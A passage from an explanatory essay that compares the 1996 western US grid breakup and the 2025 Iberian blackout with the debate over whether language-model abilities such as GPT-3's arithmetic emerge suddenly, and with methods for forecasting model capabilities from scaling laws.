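Damping on the grid dropped in steps as equipment failed, whereas each additional walker on the Millennium Bridge removed the same amount. An operator who measured the grid's damping at 3:45 pm could have seen the margin was thin, and Hauer's recordings show signs of trouble for several minutes before the breakup. But the operator could not have known that McNary was about to fail, and in Kosterev and colleagues' later simulations the grid stayed stable if McNary's generators kept running.

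### A stable simulation of an unstable grid

The standard model was a shared database of generators, lines, controls and loads, built from data that individual utilities supplied. Planners used such models to decide how much power the lines could safely carry. When the model simulated the events of 10 August, the oscillations died away quickly and the voltage did not decay. After the loss of McNary, the simulated frequency dipped only 60 per cent as far as the real one.

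Kosterev and colleagues changed five parts of the model.

| Part of the grid | In the standard model | On 10 August |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-current line to Los Angeles | Two terminals with simplified controls and steady power | Four terminals with differing controls; the power began to swing |
| Automatic control of power stations | Absent | Raised output and loaded the lines further |
| Large steam turbines | Raised output as soon as frequency fell | Often did not, since boilers can take minutes to respond |
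| Lower Columbia and nearby generators | Few of the plants' own limits on voltage support | Limiters, plant controls and one operator's intervention reduced the support |
| Customers' loads in the Northwest and Canada | Constant current | Many motors, in air conditioners and irrigation pumps |

The last row matters because motors respond differently from constant-current loads when voltage falls. A constant-current load draws less power, which relieves the grid, while a motor tends to draw nearly the same power. After the first four corrections, the simulation still had too much damping. With motors included, it closely matched the recordings. Damping after the power stations raised output was −2.62 per cent in the simulation and −2.66 per cent on the real grid. Just before separation, the figures were −6.35 and −7.62 per cent.

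Like the calculated threshold for the Millennium Bridge, this agreement was obtained by fitting a model to a known event, not by predicting it. Three engineers at the consultancy Powertech Labs reproduced the oscillations with different corrections. They calculated that the standard model had a healthy damping of 8.1 per cent, and that changing the loads and adding automatic control of power stations lowered it to −3.2 per cent, without modelling motors in detail. They concluded that weak damping of the inter-area swing caused the outage, and that adjusting stabilizers at three plants in Southern California would have prevented it. Kosterev and colleagues replied that the assumption of constant-power loads had no basis in what customers were using that day, and that falling voltage would probably have broken up the grid even without growing oscillations.

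Two sets of corrections reproduced the event, so the match alone could not show which set was right. The choice affects the remedy, because stabilizers add damping but do little for a grid that is short of voltage support. Fourteen years later, Kosterev (2013) still warned in *System Model Validation* that engineers could tune a load model to explain the past accurately, but could use it to predict future loads only in principle.

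### What utilities knew before August

The failed simulation is best described as "mis-modelled", because its equations were sound but several inputs were wrong. The outage was also a case of "unapplied" knowledge. From 1988 to 1994 a working group of the western utilities compared their models with tests and real disturbances. It found that the models underestimated the risk of the slow north–south oscillation and represented turbines too optimistically. Hauer, commenting for the group, quoted its 1992 warning that the problem "could become important as imports from Canada increase". He thought the group had already reported nearly all the modelling faults that Kosterev and colleagues found, with the possible exception of the direct-current line. Kosterev and colleagues replied that the utilities' council had approved the recommendations but not implemented them.

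There had also been a physical warning in 1976, when oscillations with zero or negative damping occurred on the grid, again with heavy exports from Canada to California and little generation on the lower Columbia. That was the last year before 1996 with such plentiful water for hydroelectric power. The twenty years between were mostly drier, so engineers learned little from them about how the grid would behave in the next wet year.

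A more recent warning came on 2 July 1996, when the western grid broke up and the north–south swing had a damping of only 1.2 per cent. WSCC's *Disturbance Report* (1996), the utilities' official account of the July outage, was not approved until 19 September, six weeks after the larger outage in August.

### Measuring the swings

Before 1996, engineers had few synchronised measurements from distant parts of the grid, so they could not see in detail which regions moved together. They now routinely get such measurements from phasor measurement units, which record voltage and current with precise time stamps. Since the outage, the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that runs much of the Northwest's transmission, has also tested the grid by deliberately disturbing it. The agency varies the power on the direct-current line or briefly switches in a large resistor at Chief Joseph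 Dam, then measures how quickly the resulting swings fade.

These measurements changed how engineers understood the grid. In 1996 they knew of two north–south modes and mostly thought the Alberta mode was the more troublesome. Trudnowski now regards the other, at 0.35 to 0.45 hertz, as the most widespread and least damped. Engineers in 1996 did not know about an east–west mode centred on Colorado, although the main lines to California had opened nearly thirty years earlier.

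The western council also began to require performance tests of power plants, with updates every five years, and to feed the results directly into its model checks, according to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015). A model that passes once can still become wrong because models "drift" from the real grid as the grid gains new loads and generators and small errors add up, according to *Use of PMUs for System Model Validation* (Allen and Kosterev, 2013).

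Damping controls have been difficult to keep in use. In 1978 engineers began using the direct-current line to counteract the swings, but they later switched the control off because it destabilised another mode of oscillation. A second version, which used measurements from across the grid, was tested until 2018 but is not operating either. The swings have been less of a problem since about 2015 because solar power in Southern California has changed the flows on the lines from Oregon.

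### Spain and Portugal, 2025

A different mechanism blacked out continental Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. The trade publication Digital Substation puts the lost load at 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal, slightly more in total than in the 1996 outage. *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the investigation by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes it as Europe's first blackout from overvoltage.

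Oscillations had appeared half an hour earlier. The first, at 0.63 hertz, mainly affected Spain and Portugal. In *Iberian blackout*, Bialek (2026) attributes it to faulty controls at a solar plant. The second, at 0.21 hertz, was a familiar inter-area swing of the Iberian peninsula against eastern Europe. Operators reconnected power lines in Spain, reduced exports to France, and switched a direct-current link with France to constant power. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, says this last measure has worked well for years.

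The first two measures stiffen the tie between regions, but they also reduce the current in each line, which raises the voltage. This happens because of reactive power, the energy that moves back and forth between electric and magnetic fields without reaching customers. A line's electric field supplies reactive power, and its magnetic field absorbs it in proportion to the square of the current. A lightly loaded line supplies more than it absorbs, which pushes the voltage up.

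Conventional power stations can absorb excess reactive power, but some in Spain absorbed less than the rules required. Wind and solar plants there kept their reactive power at a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage. Operators had to connect additional absorbing coils by hand, and were using only about 58 per cent of the available capacity when the voltage began to rise.

1. At 12:32:57 a transformer in Granada tripped and disconnected 355 megawatts of generation, along with the reactive power it had been absorbing. The voltage rose.
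2. Twenty seconds later, plants in Badajoz producing 727 megawatts disconnected, followed within a second by another 928 megawatts across five provinces. Each loss raised the voltage further.
3. At 12:33:19 the peninsula began to lose step with the rest of Europe. Automatic systems disconnected customers to support the falling frequency, but this also lightened the lines and raised the voltage again.
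4. By 12:33:21 all the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had tripped.

According to part of the final report, reprinted in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), the voltage in Spain was more than 10 per cent above normal for only 16 seconds, while an official voltage violation requires more than 30 seconds. None of the earlier oscillations had broken any of the official warning criteria.

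The oscillations' role is less clear. ENTSO-E thinks the operators' measures successfully damped them, while EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, found damping close to zero and thought the measures had treated only the symptoms. The same kind of slow inter-area oscillation returned on 1 May with no reported loss of generation, according to Agora Energiewende's *The Iberian Blackout*. Such an oscillation was therefore not enough by itself to cause a blackout.

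### Larger grids and different equipment

The growth of both grids created their slow swings, which occur only where distant regions are joined. That growth does not explain why the western swing got larger in 1996, after fading harmlessly on most days for decades. Heavier flows, faster exciters, failed lines and poorly adjusted controls determined whether the damping was positive, and so whether the swing shrank or got larger. The power a line carries is also a kind of scale, and utilities had increased it without strengthening the grid to match.

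In Spain, the grid's equipment mattered more than its size. Wind and solar supplied about 70 per cent of generation, and only ten conventional plants were providing continuous voltage control, few of them in the south, where they would have helped most. Damián Cortinas, chair of ENTSO-E's board, said even doubling Spain's connections to its neighbours would not have stopped the blackout, according to The Sun's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*. He also said Spain's growing reliance on renewable energy played no role, while Bialek blames controls that had not kept up with that growth. Both could be right if the fault lay in how Spain controlled its wind and solar plants. Portugal required such plants to help control the voltage, and no generators disconnected there until Spain's collapse was well under way.

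The Spanish voltage rise was mainly an "untested" surprise. Engineers understood how a lightly loaded line affects voltage, and they could have simulated what would happen if plants disconnected after the operators had damped an oscillation. But many plants' protection settings did not match the requirements, so a simulation without the real settings might have repeated the mistake of 1996. The 0.63-hertz oscillation is closer to "unknown". It came from software-controlled equipment, which can behave differently after a change of settings even if the grid stays the same size. Bialek reports many spontaneous oscillations of this type around the world and says engineers still do not understand them well.

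## Arithmetic in language models: sudden ability or effect of scoring

In 2020 OpenAI trained eight versions of a language model called GPT-3, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens of text. The largest could add three-digit numbers, although it had not been trained specifically for arithmetic, while versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters almost never could. Researchers disagree about whether the larger models themselves changed abruptly or only their scores did, whereas everyone agrees that a bridge collapse or a grid breakup is abrupt. In 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness in language models as contested.

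### Addition in GPT-3 and the 2022 definition

OpenAI's researchers tested arithmetic by few-shot prompting. They gave the model a few solved sums followed by a new one, and let it continue the text without further training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that the largest version solved every two-digit addition, 80.2 per cent of three-digit additions and 29.2 per cent of two-digit multiplications. The second largest, with 13 billion parameters, solved only half of the two-digit additions and subtractions. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) reports three-digit addition scores of under 1 per cent for every version below 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. OpenAI trained no version between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so there are no measurements in the steepest part of the curve.

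Wei and colleagues collected many results of this kind in 2022. They counted a task as emergent if scores stayed near chance up to some scale and then rose well above it. (Chance is 25 per cent on a question with four options and close to zero on a sum.) These are their figures for arithmetic, including some for LaMDA, a family of Google models:

| Task | Model | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
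|---|---|---|---|
| 3-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| 3-digit addition and subtraction, 2-digit multiplication | LaMDA | 68 billion | about 10²³ |
| 4- and 5-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| 8-digit addition with written working | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |

Researchers gave the model in the last row extra training in writing out its intermediate steps. Writing them out then improved its results with about 1/3,500 of the compute that GPT-3 needed for shorter sums. GPT-3 had no such training, so the comparison is uneven, but it suggests that the threshold depends on how a model is trained and tested as well as on the task.

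The other emergent tasks ranged from unscrambling words to answering exam questions in 57 subjects. Two of the paper's authors also hand-sorted the 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of tests contributed by many researchers. They classed 67 tasks as emergent, of which 25 first rose above chance with GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42 with PaLM, a later Google model family. Another 58 tasks improved smoothly, no model beat chance on 45, and 40 fitted none of these groups. Tasks involving analogies, word meanings, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding were the most likely to be emergent.

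A fairly low share of arithmetic tasks were emergent, and the tasks were spread across the groups. "Modified arithmetic" was emergent, five versions of "simple arithmetic" improved smoothly, and performance on "multistep arithmetic" stayed at chance. The task named just "arithmetic" began to improve sharply at 1 billion parameters and was among the 40 that fitted none of the groups. So even in 2022, the evidence did not show that arithmetic ability in general appears suddenly.

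People have also expected too little of scale. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that its basic design was at fault. PaLM later did better than chance with about eight times the compute and no major change of design. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) lists the unpredictable arrival of specific skills as one of its eight points, and adds that researchers apparently discovered GPT-3's few-shot learning only after training the model.

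### Every digit has to be right

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) proposed that the scoring method creates the jump in arithmetic scores. Their argument relies on the definition of loss as the negative logarithm of a probability.

1. Suppose that the loss on each digit of an answer falls smoothly as models get larger.
2. The probability of getting a digit right is then p = e^(−loss), which rises smoothly.
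3. If an answer has L digits and the model gets each one right independently, the probability that the whole answer is right is p^L.
4. The expected number of wrong digits is L(1 − p), which changes in proportion to p.

A model that gets each digit right with probability 0.5 has a 3 per cent chance of getting a five-digit answer fully correct. That chance rises to 33 per cent when the probability per digit is 0.8, and to 77 per cent when it is 0.95. The average number of wrong digits falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25. The next table shows a hypothetical family of models whose loss per digit halves with every tenfold increase in size.

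| Parameters | Loss per digit | One digit right | All five right | Average wrong digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2.40 | 9% | 0.0006% | 4.5 |
| 1 billion | 1.20 | 30% | 0.25% | 3.5 |
| 10 billion | 0.60 | 55% | 5% | 2.3 |
| 100 billion | 0.30 | 74% | 22% | 1.3 |
| 1 trillion | 0.15 | 86% | 47% | 0.7 |

A small test makes the jump look sharper. On 100 questions, the 1-billion-parameter model has a 78 per cent chance of scoring zero. On 10,000 questions, it would get about 25 right, enough for a researcher to see that it was already better than the smaller model.

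Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that digits are not independent. A mistake in carrying can make the next digit wrong too. If mistakes cluster like this, more answers are entirely correct than p^L gives. The formula is still useful for a rough check on GPT-3. If a three-digit sum has three digits in its answer, a score of 1 per cent means p is about 0.22, 8 per cent means 0.43 and 80 per cent means 0.93. The chance of getting one digit right therefore also rose a long way, but a model with a score of 1 per cent would already have got each digit right about twice as often as random guessing.

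### Re-scored sums and artificial jumps

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four publicly available versions of GPT-3, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They scored the same answers in two ways. When only a perfect answer counted, scores on answers of four or five digits jumped as model size increased. When they instead counted how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct each answer, performance improved gradually. With more test questions, even the smallest version got answers exactly right more often than chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as predicted by p^L, where p is the chance of getting each token right and L is the number of tokens in the answer.

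This is good evidence that scoring contributed to the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic. But the curves have only four points, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, where most of the jump happens. The underlying ability could still have improved suddenly in that range, even though a line through the points looks smooth.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also surveyed the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench, using a score that divides the total change in performance by the typical change from one model size to the next. A single large jump among small steps gives a high score. At most five metrics showed possible jumps. In a separate list that Wei had labelled by hand, more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One gives credit only when the model's output exactly matches the correct text, and the other only when the model's top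 choice is the correct option.

The 92 per cent figure means less if most tasks use one of those two metrics. Tasks with one exact answer tend to get exact scoring, so the survey can't fully separate the effect of the task from the effect of the metric. Schaeffer and colleagues add that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families. That gives some 88,000 combinations, enough for a few jumps to appear by chance. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a jump. The mirage paper uses a task about chemical elements as its example of a published emergent ability, but Wei and colleagues list the same task as improving smoothly.

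Schaeffer and colleagues used image models to show that a metric alone can create a jump, because they knew of no reports of sudden abilities in such models. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only the images whose error was below a fixed cut-off, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Networks that classify handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they had to get several characters right to score at all. These experiments show that strict scoring can produce a jump, but they don't show that it produced every jump in language models.

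The paper says that nothing in it should be read as a claim that large language models cannot have emergent abilities. Rylan Schaeffer was less cautious when he told Stanford HAI, his university's institute for human-centred AI, that "the mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric."

### Whether a smooth score measures the ability

Jason Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023) that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it is little evidence of whether the model can add. This is a sound reason to use exact scoring when the exact answer matters, as in a payroll calculation. It does not refute Schaeffer and colleagues, who asked whether the models' outputs changed abruptly.

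Wei has more direct evidence on that question from 2022, when he and his colleagues re-scored three emergent text tasks with all the metrics that BIG-Bench provided and found that the jumps remained. These metrics included BLEU and ROUGE, which compare an answer's wording with a reference text and can give partial credit. Simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by showing that BLEU and ROUGE can themselves change sharply after a small change in the error rate. BLEU can even give a perfect three-word answer a score of zero. However, Wei also found a large kink in the loss itself on a task that involves writing words in the phonetic alphabet.

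A smooth score may also improve for reasons unrelated to the task. Schaeffer and colleagues removed jumps from LaMDA's multiple-choice results by switching to the Brier score. This score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer (1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest), so lower is better. A model that puts all its probability on a random option in each four-option question has an average Brier score of 1.5. If it instead gives each option a probability of 25 per cent, the score falls to 0.75, although the model is no better at picking out the right answer.

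Something like this seems to have happened in LaMDA. On three multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the loss on the right answers fell steadily while accuracy was still near chance. But the loss on the wrong answers fell too, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. The two losses diverged only at the scale where accuracy rose substantially. For these tasks, the smooth curve before the jump is weak evidence that the models were gradually learning to choose the right answer.

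### A threshold in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted test scores against loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores on 12 tests, whatever their size.

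On eight of the tests, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (English and Chinese exam questions, and maths word problems in both languages), they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues repeated the analysis on the exam questions with two continuous metrics. The Brier score improved somewhat even before the threshold, but they warned that a better Brier score does not always mean better performance. The probability that a model gave to the correct option also began to rise near the threshold. This probability is better evidence because spreading guesses more evenly can improve the Brier score but leaves the average probability of the correct option at 25 per cent.

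The threshold is harder to interpret. A loss of 2.2 marks it only for one body of text and one way of splitting that text into tokens. All 28 smaller models that Du and colleagues trained for a second experiment stayed close to chance on the four tests, so the evidence for the threshold comes mainly from three long training runs. If the threshold holds, a forecaster could use a scaling law to work out how much compute the next similar model needs to reach it, but only after an earlier model has crossed it. On the Millennium Bridge, by contrast, damping fell smoothly as the crowd grew, and the critical value of zero could be derived from theory beforehand.

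### Variation between training runs

A number called the seed determines a model's random starting parameters and the shuffled order of its training text. Researchers usually train only one large model at each size, so they don't see how much the result depends on the seed. To find out, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small models at each of several sizes to add numbers, changing only the seed within each size. The models learned from sums of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit sums.

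At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that did well on the longer sums and one that did badly. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, except for an early jump when the networks went from two layers to three, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact scoring with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer.

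Training only one model at each size can make a gradual change look sudden. In an invented example, five model sizes, from smallest to largest, have a 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent chance of learning a skill. Someone who trains one model of each size has a 57 per cent chance of seeing only failures up to some size and only successes above it. The apparent threshold could easily fall at a different size with another set of random seeds.

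Zhao and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in Qwen2.5, a family of published language models. Training such models from scratch many times would cost too much, so they reset part of each one to random values and retrained it 80 times. The retraining text included some of the exam questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects.

- With 5 per cent exam questions, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero.
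- With 10 per cent, some still scored near zero, while others reached 25 per cent or more.
- With more than 20 per cent, all 80 scored around 25 per cent or better.
- With 10 per cent, every copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model also scored around 25 per cent or better.

Random guessing gives 25 per cent, so the jump came mostly from models learning to answer with one of the four letters, not from knowing more about the subjects. The models still fell into separate groups when measured by their loss on the exam questions, but their ordinary training losses formed a single group. A developer could therefore predict the next model's training loss accurately and still not know which group it would join.

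These experiments support parts of both positions. Individual models either had the skill or lacked it, but the odds of learning it changed gradually over much of the range. There was also a minimum size, since addition models with only one layer never managed the longer sums, however wide the researchers made them. The odds may not behave the same way in the largest models, and repeating those training runs enough times to check would be far too expensive.

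### Finding the right tokens

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined the internal workings of models to find when a skill appears. They used Pythia models, which have copies saved throughout training, and studied ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model received a sequence of digits followed by the start of the same sequence, and had to supply the next digit.

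Some of the smaller models never learned this. At both 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten models learned it, but at different points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average. In each run, the probability given to the right digit stayed very low and then rose sharply from one saved copy of the model to the next. The p^L argument cannot explain this rise, because the answer is a single token and probability is a continuous metric.

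The rise seems to come from changes in the model's attention heads, which control how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. Before the rise, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text. Afterwards, one focused on the previous token and another on the digit to copy. Baherwani and colleagues transferred the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later version of the model to the earlier one, changing nothing else, and the earlier version then gave the right answer a much higher probability.

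This is direct but limited evidence of an abrupt change inside a model. The researchers chose the 16 heads because they had the largest effect, and most of the saved copies are 1,000 training steps apart, so the change may have been gradual over that interval. The change also happened during training, so it does not show that a slight increase in model size would abruptly improve performance. Averaging over seeds gives a more gradual trend with size.

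The study also trained small models on an artificial problem in which each output depends on whether the sum of three particular inputs, out of 16, is odd or even. The models made no progress for long periods and then learned one output at a time. When the researchers steered the models' attention towards the right inputs, they learned smoothly and almost at once, so the slow part was finding those inputs. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) describes earlier work on a similar odd-or-even problem, in which the loss fell abruptly while the network's weights on the relevant inputs grew gradually. Those weights gave a smooth measure of progress, but tracking them required already knowing which inputs mattered.

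Few-shot arithmetic likewise requires a model to use examples given earlier in the prompt. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Lu and colleagues argued in 2024 that supposedly emergent abilities come from a combination of learning from the prompt, memory and knowledge of language. If so, GPT-3's larger versions may have been better at using the examples as well as at arithmetic. The test would then have measured both skills, but that would not explain why scores rose when they did.

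### What a forecaster could have known

Schaeffer and colleagues have the better case on GPT-3's arithmetic. They showed that much of the jump comes from requiring every digit to be right, and none of the later experiments tested GPT-3's arithmetic. Du, Zhao, Baherwani and their colleagues have established that some jumps remain under continuous metrics, but their evidence comes from exam questions and from models much smaller than the largest ones. Zhao and colleagues' results also suggest that some apparent size thresholds are partly due to luck.

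Neither result is a forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues drew their smooth curves after the 175-billion-parameter model existed, which is much easier than predicting them beforehand. Wei's best objection in 2023 was that he had seen no substantial evidence that smooth metrics could be used to predict exact scores, though later forecasting methods have tried to do this. He also wrote that some behaviours could not be predicted even from models with half the compute.

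A rough calculation suggests that the curves could have helped. Under the p^L formula, the negative logarithm of the accuracy is L times the loss, so it should also fall as a power law. If the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 solved 1 per cent of three-digit additions, that score and the 8 per cent at 13 billion give a prediction of 39 per cent at 175 billion. If the smaller version solved only 0.1 per cent, the prediction is 62 per cent. The real score was 80 per cent, so both predictions are too low, but either would have given OpenAI reason to expect a large rise. OpenAI would have needed thousands of test questions to choose between them, because 100 questions are too few to reliably distinguish 1 per cent from 0.1 per cent.

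The size of GPT-3's improvement at addition was therefore largely an "untested" surprise. Addition is an easy case because anyone can write more sums and everyone knows the answers are made of digits. Windows on Theory points out that for many tasks, particularly those that need a long chain of reasoning, nobody knows how to divide the work into simpler, predictable parts until a model has succeeded. The loss threshold for exam questions was closer to "unknown", because no theory gave its value and no smaller model had reached it.

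## Forecasting a model's abilities before training it: GPT-4 and later work

Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it predicted the model's final loss and how often the model would solve certain programming problems. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how it made both predictions. They could have turned out wrong, unlike the smooth curves that researchers drew for GPT-3's arithmetic after the fact. Later researchers have tried to forecast scores on many more tests, including some on which small models do no better than chance.

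### The two GPT-4 forecasts

For the loss, OpenAI trained smaller models in the same way, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c,

where b is negative and c is the floor. This is the basic scaling law with different letters. The test text was OpenAI's own program code, which it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the large run began, without using any partial results, and GPT-4's final loss landed very close to the curve.

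The coding forecast used HumanEval, a set of programming tasks in Python. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI fitted

−(average of log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The average is over a group of problems, and α and k are positive constants.

In an invented example, the left-hand side is 5.0 for a model with a 100,000th of the target's compute and 3.0 for one with a thousandth. Each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies it by 0.6, which gives about 1.4 for the full model. The typical pass rate (the geometric mean) rises from 0.7 per cent to 5 per cent to 25 per cent. On an ordinary graph, this would look like an ability appearing suddenly, much as slow gains in accuracy per digit looked like a jump in addition.

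Zero has no logarithm, so the method cannot use a problem that a small model never solves. Very low pass rates also take many attempts to measure. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average, a researcher needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. OpenAI therefore kept only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well the smaller models did on them. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were almost as good. On the easiest group, GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

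OpenAI registered the coding forecasts before training ended and used only information available before training began, which makes them much stronger evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. But the forecasts cover only problems that even small models occasionally solved. If GPT-4 had acquired an ability that the smaller models completely lacked, it would have shown up in the problems OpenAI left out. OpenAI also conceded that some abilities were still hard to predict, and gave the example of a task on which performance had fallen as models got larger, until GPT-4 reversed the decline.

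### From compute to loss to score

Forecasters usually fit a scaling law to predict the next model's loss, then use a second curve to convert that loss into a test score. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this for its Llama 3 models, using the loss on the correct answers instead of the loss on general text.

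The second curve is usually S-shaped. With the signs rearranged, the version that Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) give in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* is

score = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀))).

Here b is the score from guessing and a + b is the highest possible score. L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between those two scores, and k sets how steep the curve is.

In an invented example, a four-option test has b = 25 per cent, a = 70 per cent, k = 10 and L₀ = 2.2. A model with a loss of 2.5 scores 28 per cent, one with 2.2 scores 60 per cent, and one with 2.0 scores 87 per cent. Near a loss of 2.2, an error of 0.03 in the predicted loss changes the predicted score by 5 points. In the first section's example, leaving the floor out of the scaling law produced the same 0.03 error when the law was extrapolated by a factor of only ten.

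Predictions of loss from compute are often wrong because researchers have not tuned their small models well enough. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with 268 million. They varied the hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that a developer chooses before training. With 4 combinations per model size, they could see no scaling law. With 64, they could see the law but it extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256.

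Small models are more sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character (another unit of loss) of the best result, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Trying four random combinations at the larger size therefore gives the same chance of finding a good one, about 73 per cent, as trying sixteen at the smaller size. With too little tuning, the small models perform worse than they could, so the fitted curve tends to be too steep and the forecast too optimistic. Lourie and colleagues add that even with good tuning, extrapolating the loss compounds small errors.

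The curve from loss to score has a different weakness, since it may not hold when the training data change. Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, but they had trained all of them on the same mixture of text. According to Lourie and colleagues, later work found the same pattern across different network designs, as long as the training data stayed fixed.

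A model's loss does not predict its abilities well when comparing models from different developers. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters by their loss on ordinary web text and compared this order with the models' scores on six hard tests of mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. The average rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A developer that keeps its data fixed can therefore learn much more from the loss than someone comparing rival companies' models.

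### Wrong answers and unreliable trends

Multiple-choice tests add another difficulty, because the score depends on more than how probable the right answer is. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed the calculation of a score from start to finish, using five model families and twelve tests:

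1. The model gives a probability to the correct answer, out of everything it could write next. The logarithm of this probability rises fairly predictably with compute.
2. The researcher divides that probability by the total for all the options on offer.
3. The researcher marks the question correct if the right option has the highest probability.

Suppose a small model assigns a probability of 4 per cent to the right answer and 2 per cent to each of three wrong ones. The rest goes to text that isn't one of the options. The model gets the question right because the right answer is the most probable of the four. A larger model assigns 30 per cent to the right answer but 35 per cent to one tempting wrong answer. It gets the question wrong, even though its probability for the right answer is more than seven times as high.

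Schaeffer and colleagues tested how closely several metrics followed compute on each question in a test of difficult school science. The log probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of the questions. When they divided the right answer's probability by the total probability of the available options, that share fell to about 40 per cent. Scoring answers as right or wrong weakened the correlation further. The Brier score, one of the smooth metrics in the dispute over GPT-3's arithmetic, did not restore it, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options.

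Averaging over many questions doesn't cancel out these fluctuations. A shift of probability between two wrong answers may change nothing, or it may push one of them above the right answer. A good forecast would need a separate trend for every wrong option on every question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options generally rise together as compute increases, a pattern such a forecast could use. But for a given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. The researchers left open whether anyone could extrapolate the trends accurately. A coding test has no fixed list of wrong answers, which may be one reason OpenAI's forecast worked.

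Nicholas Lourie and others reported in 2025 that as little as 39 per cent of tasks scale reliably. Lourie and colleagues, who cite this result in a 2026 paper, think part of the irregularity comes from poor tuning of the underlying models, which makes downstream trends even harder to find than trends in loss. Gadre and others, whose work Schaeffer and colleagues cite, found clearer trends in averages of dozens of tests than in single tests.

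Krajewski and colleagues, who work at Apple, are more optimistic about single tests. They argue that two fitted curves compound each other's errors, and they predict accuracy directly from compute:

−log Q = A/C^α.

Q is the accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores zero, and A and α are constants for each test. The formula closely resembles OpenAI's, but uses the accuracy over a whole test instead of the average log pass rate. They fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points over twelve popular tests, ranging from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

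These results are compatible with the figure of 39 per cent. Krajewski and colleagues trained all the models themselves, with consistent methods and 20 training tokens per parameter. They also dropped any run that scored less than five points above chance, because such scores were too noisy for a good fit. Their law therefore works once an ability has begun to show, but doesn't predict when that will happen. Their largest models used only about an eighth of GPT-3's training compute.

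### Abilities that small models do not yet show

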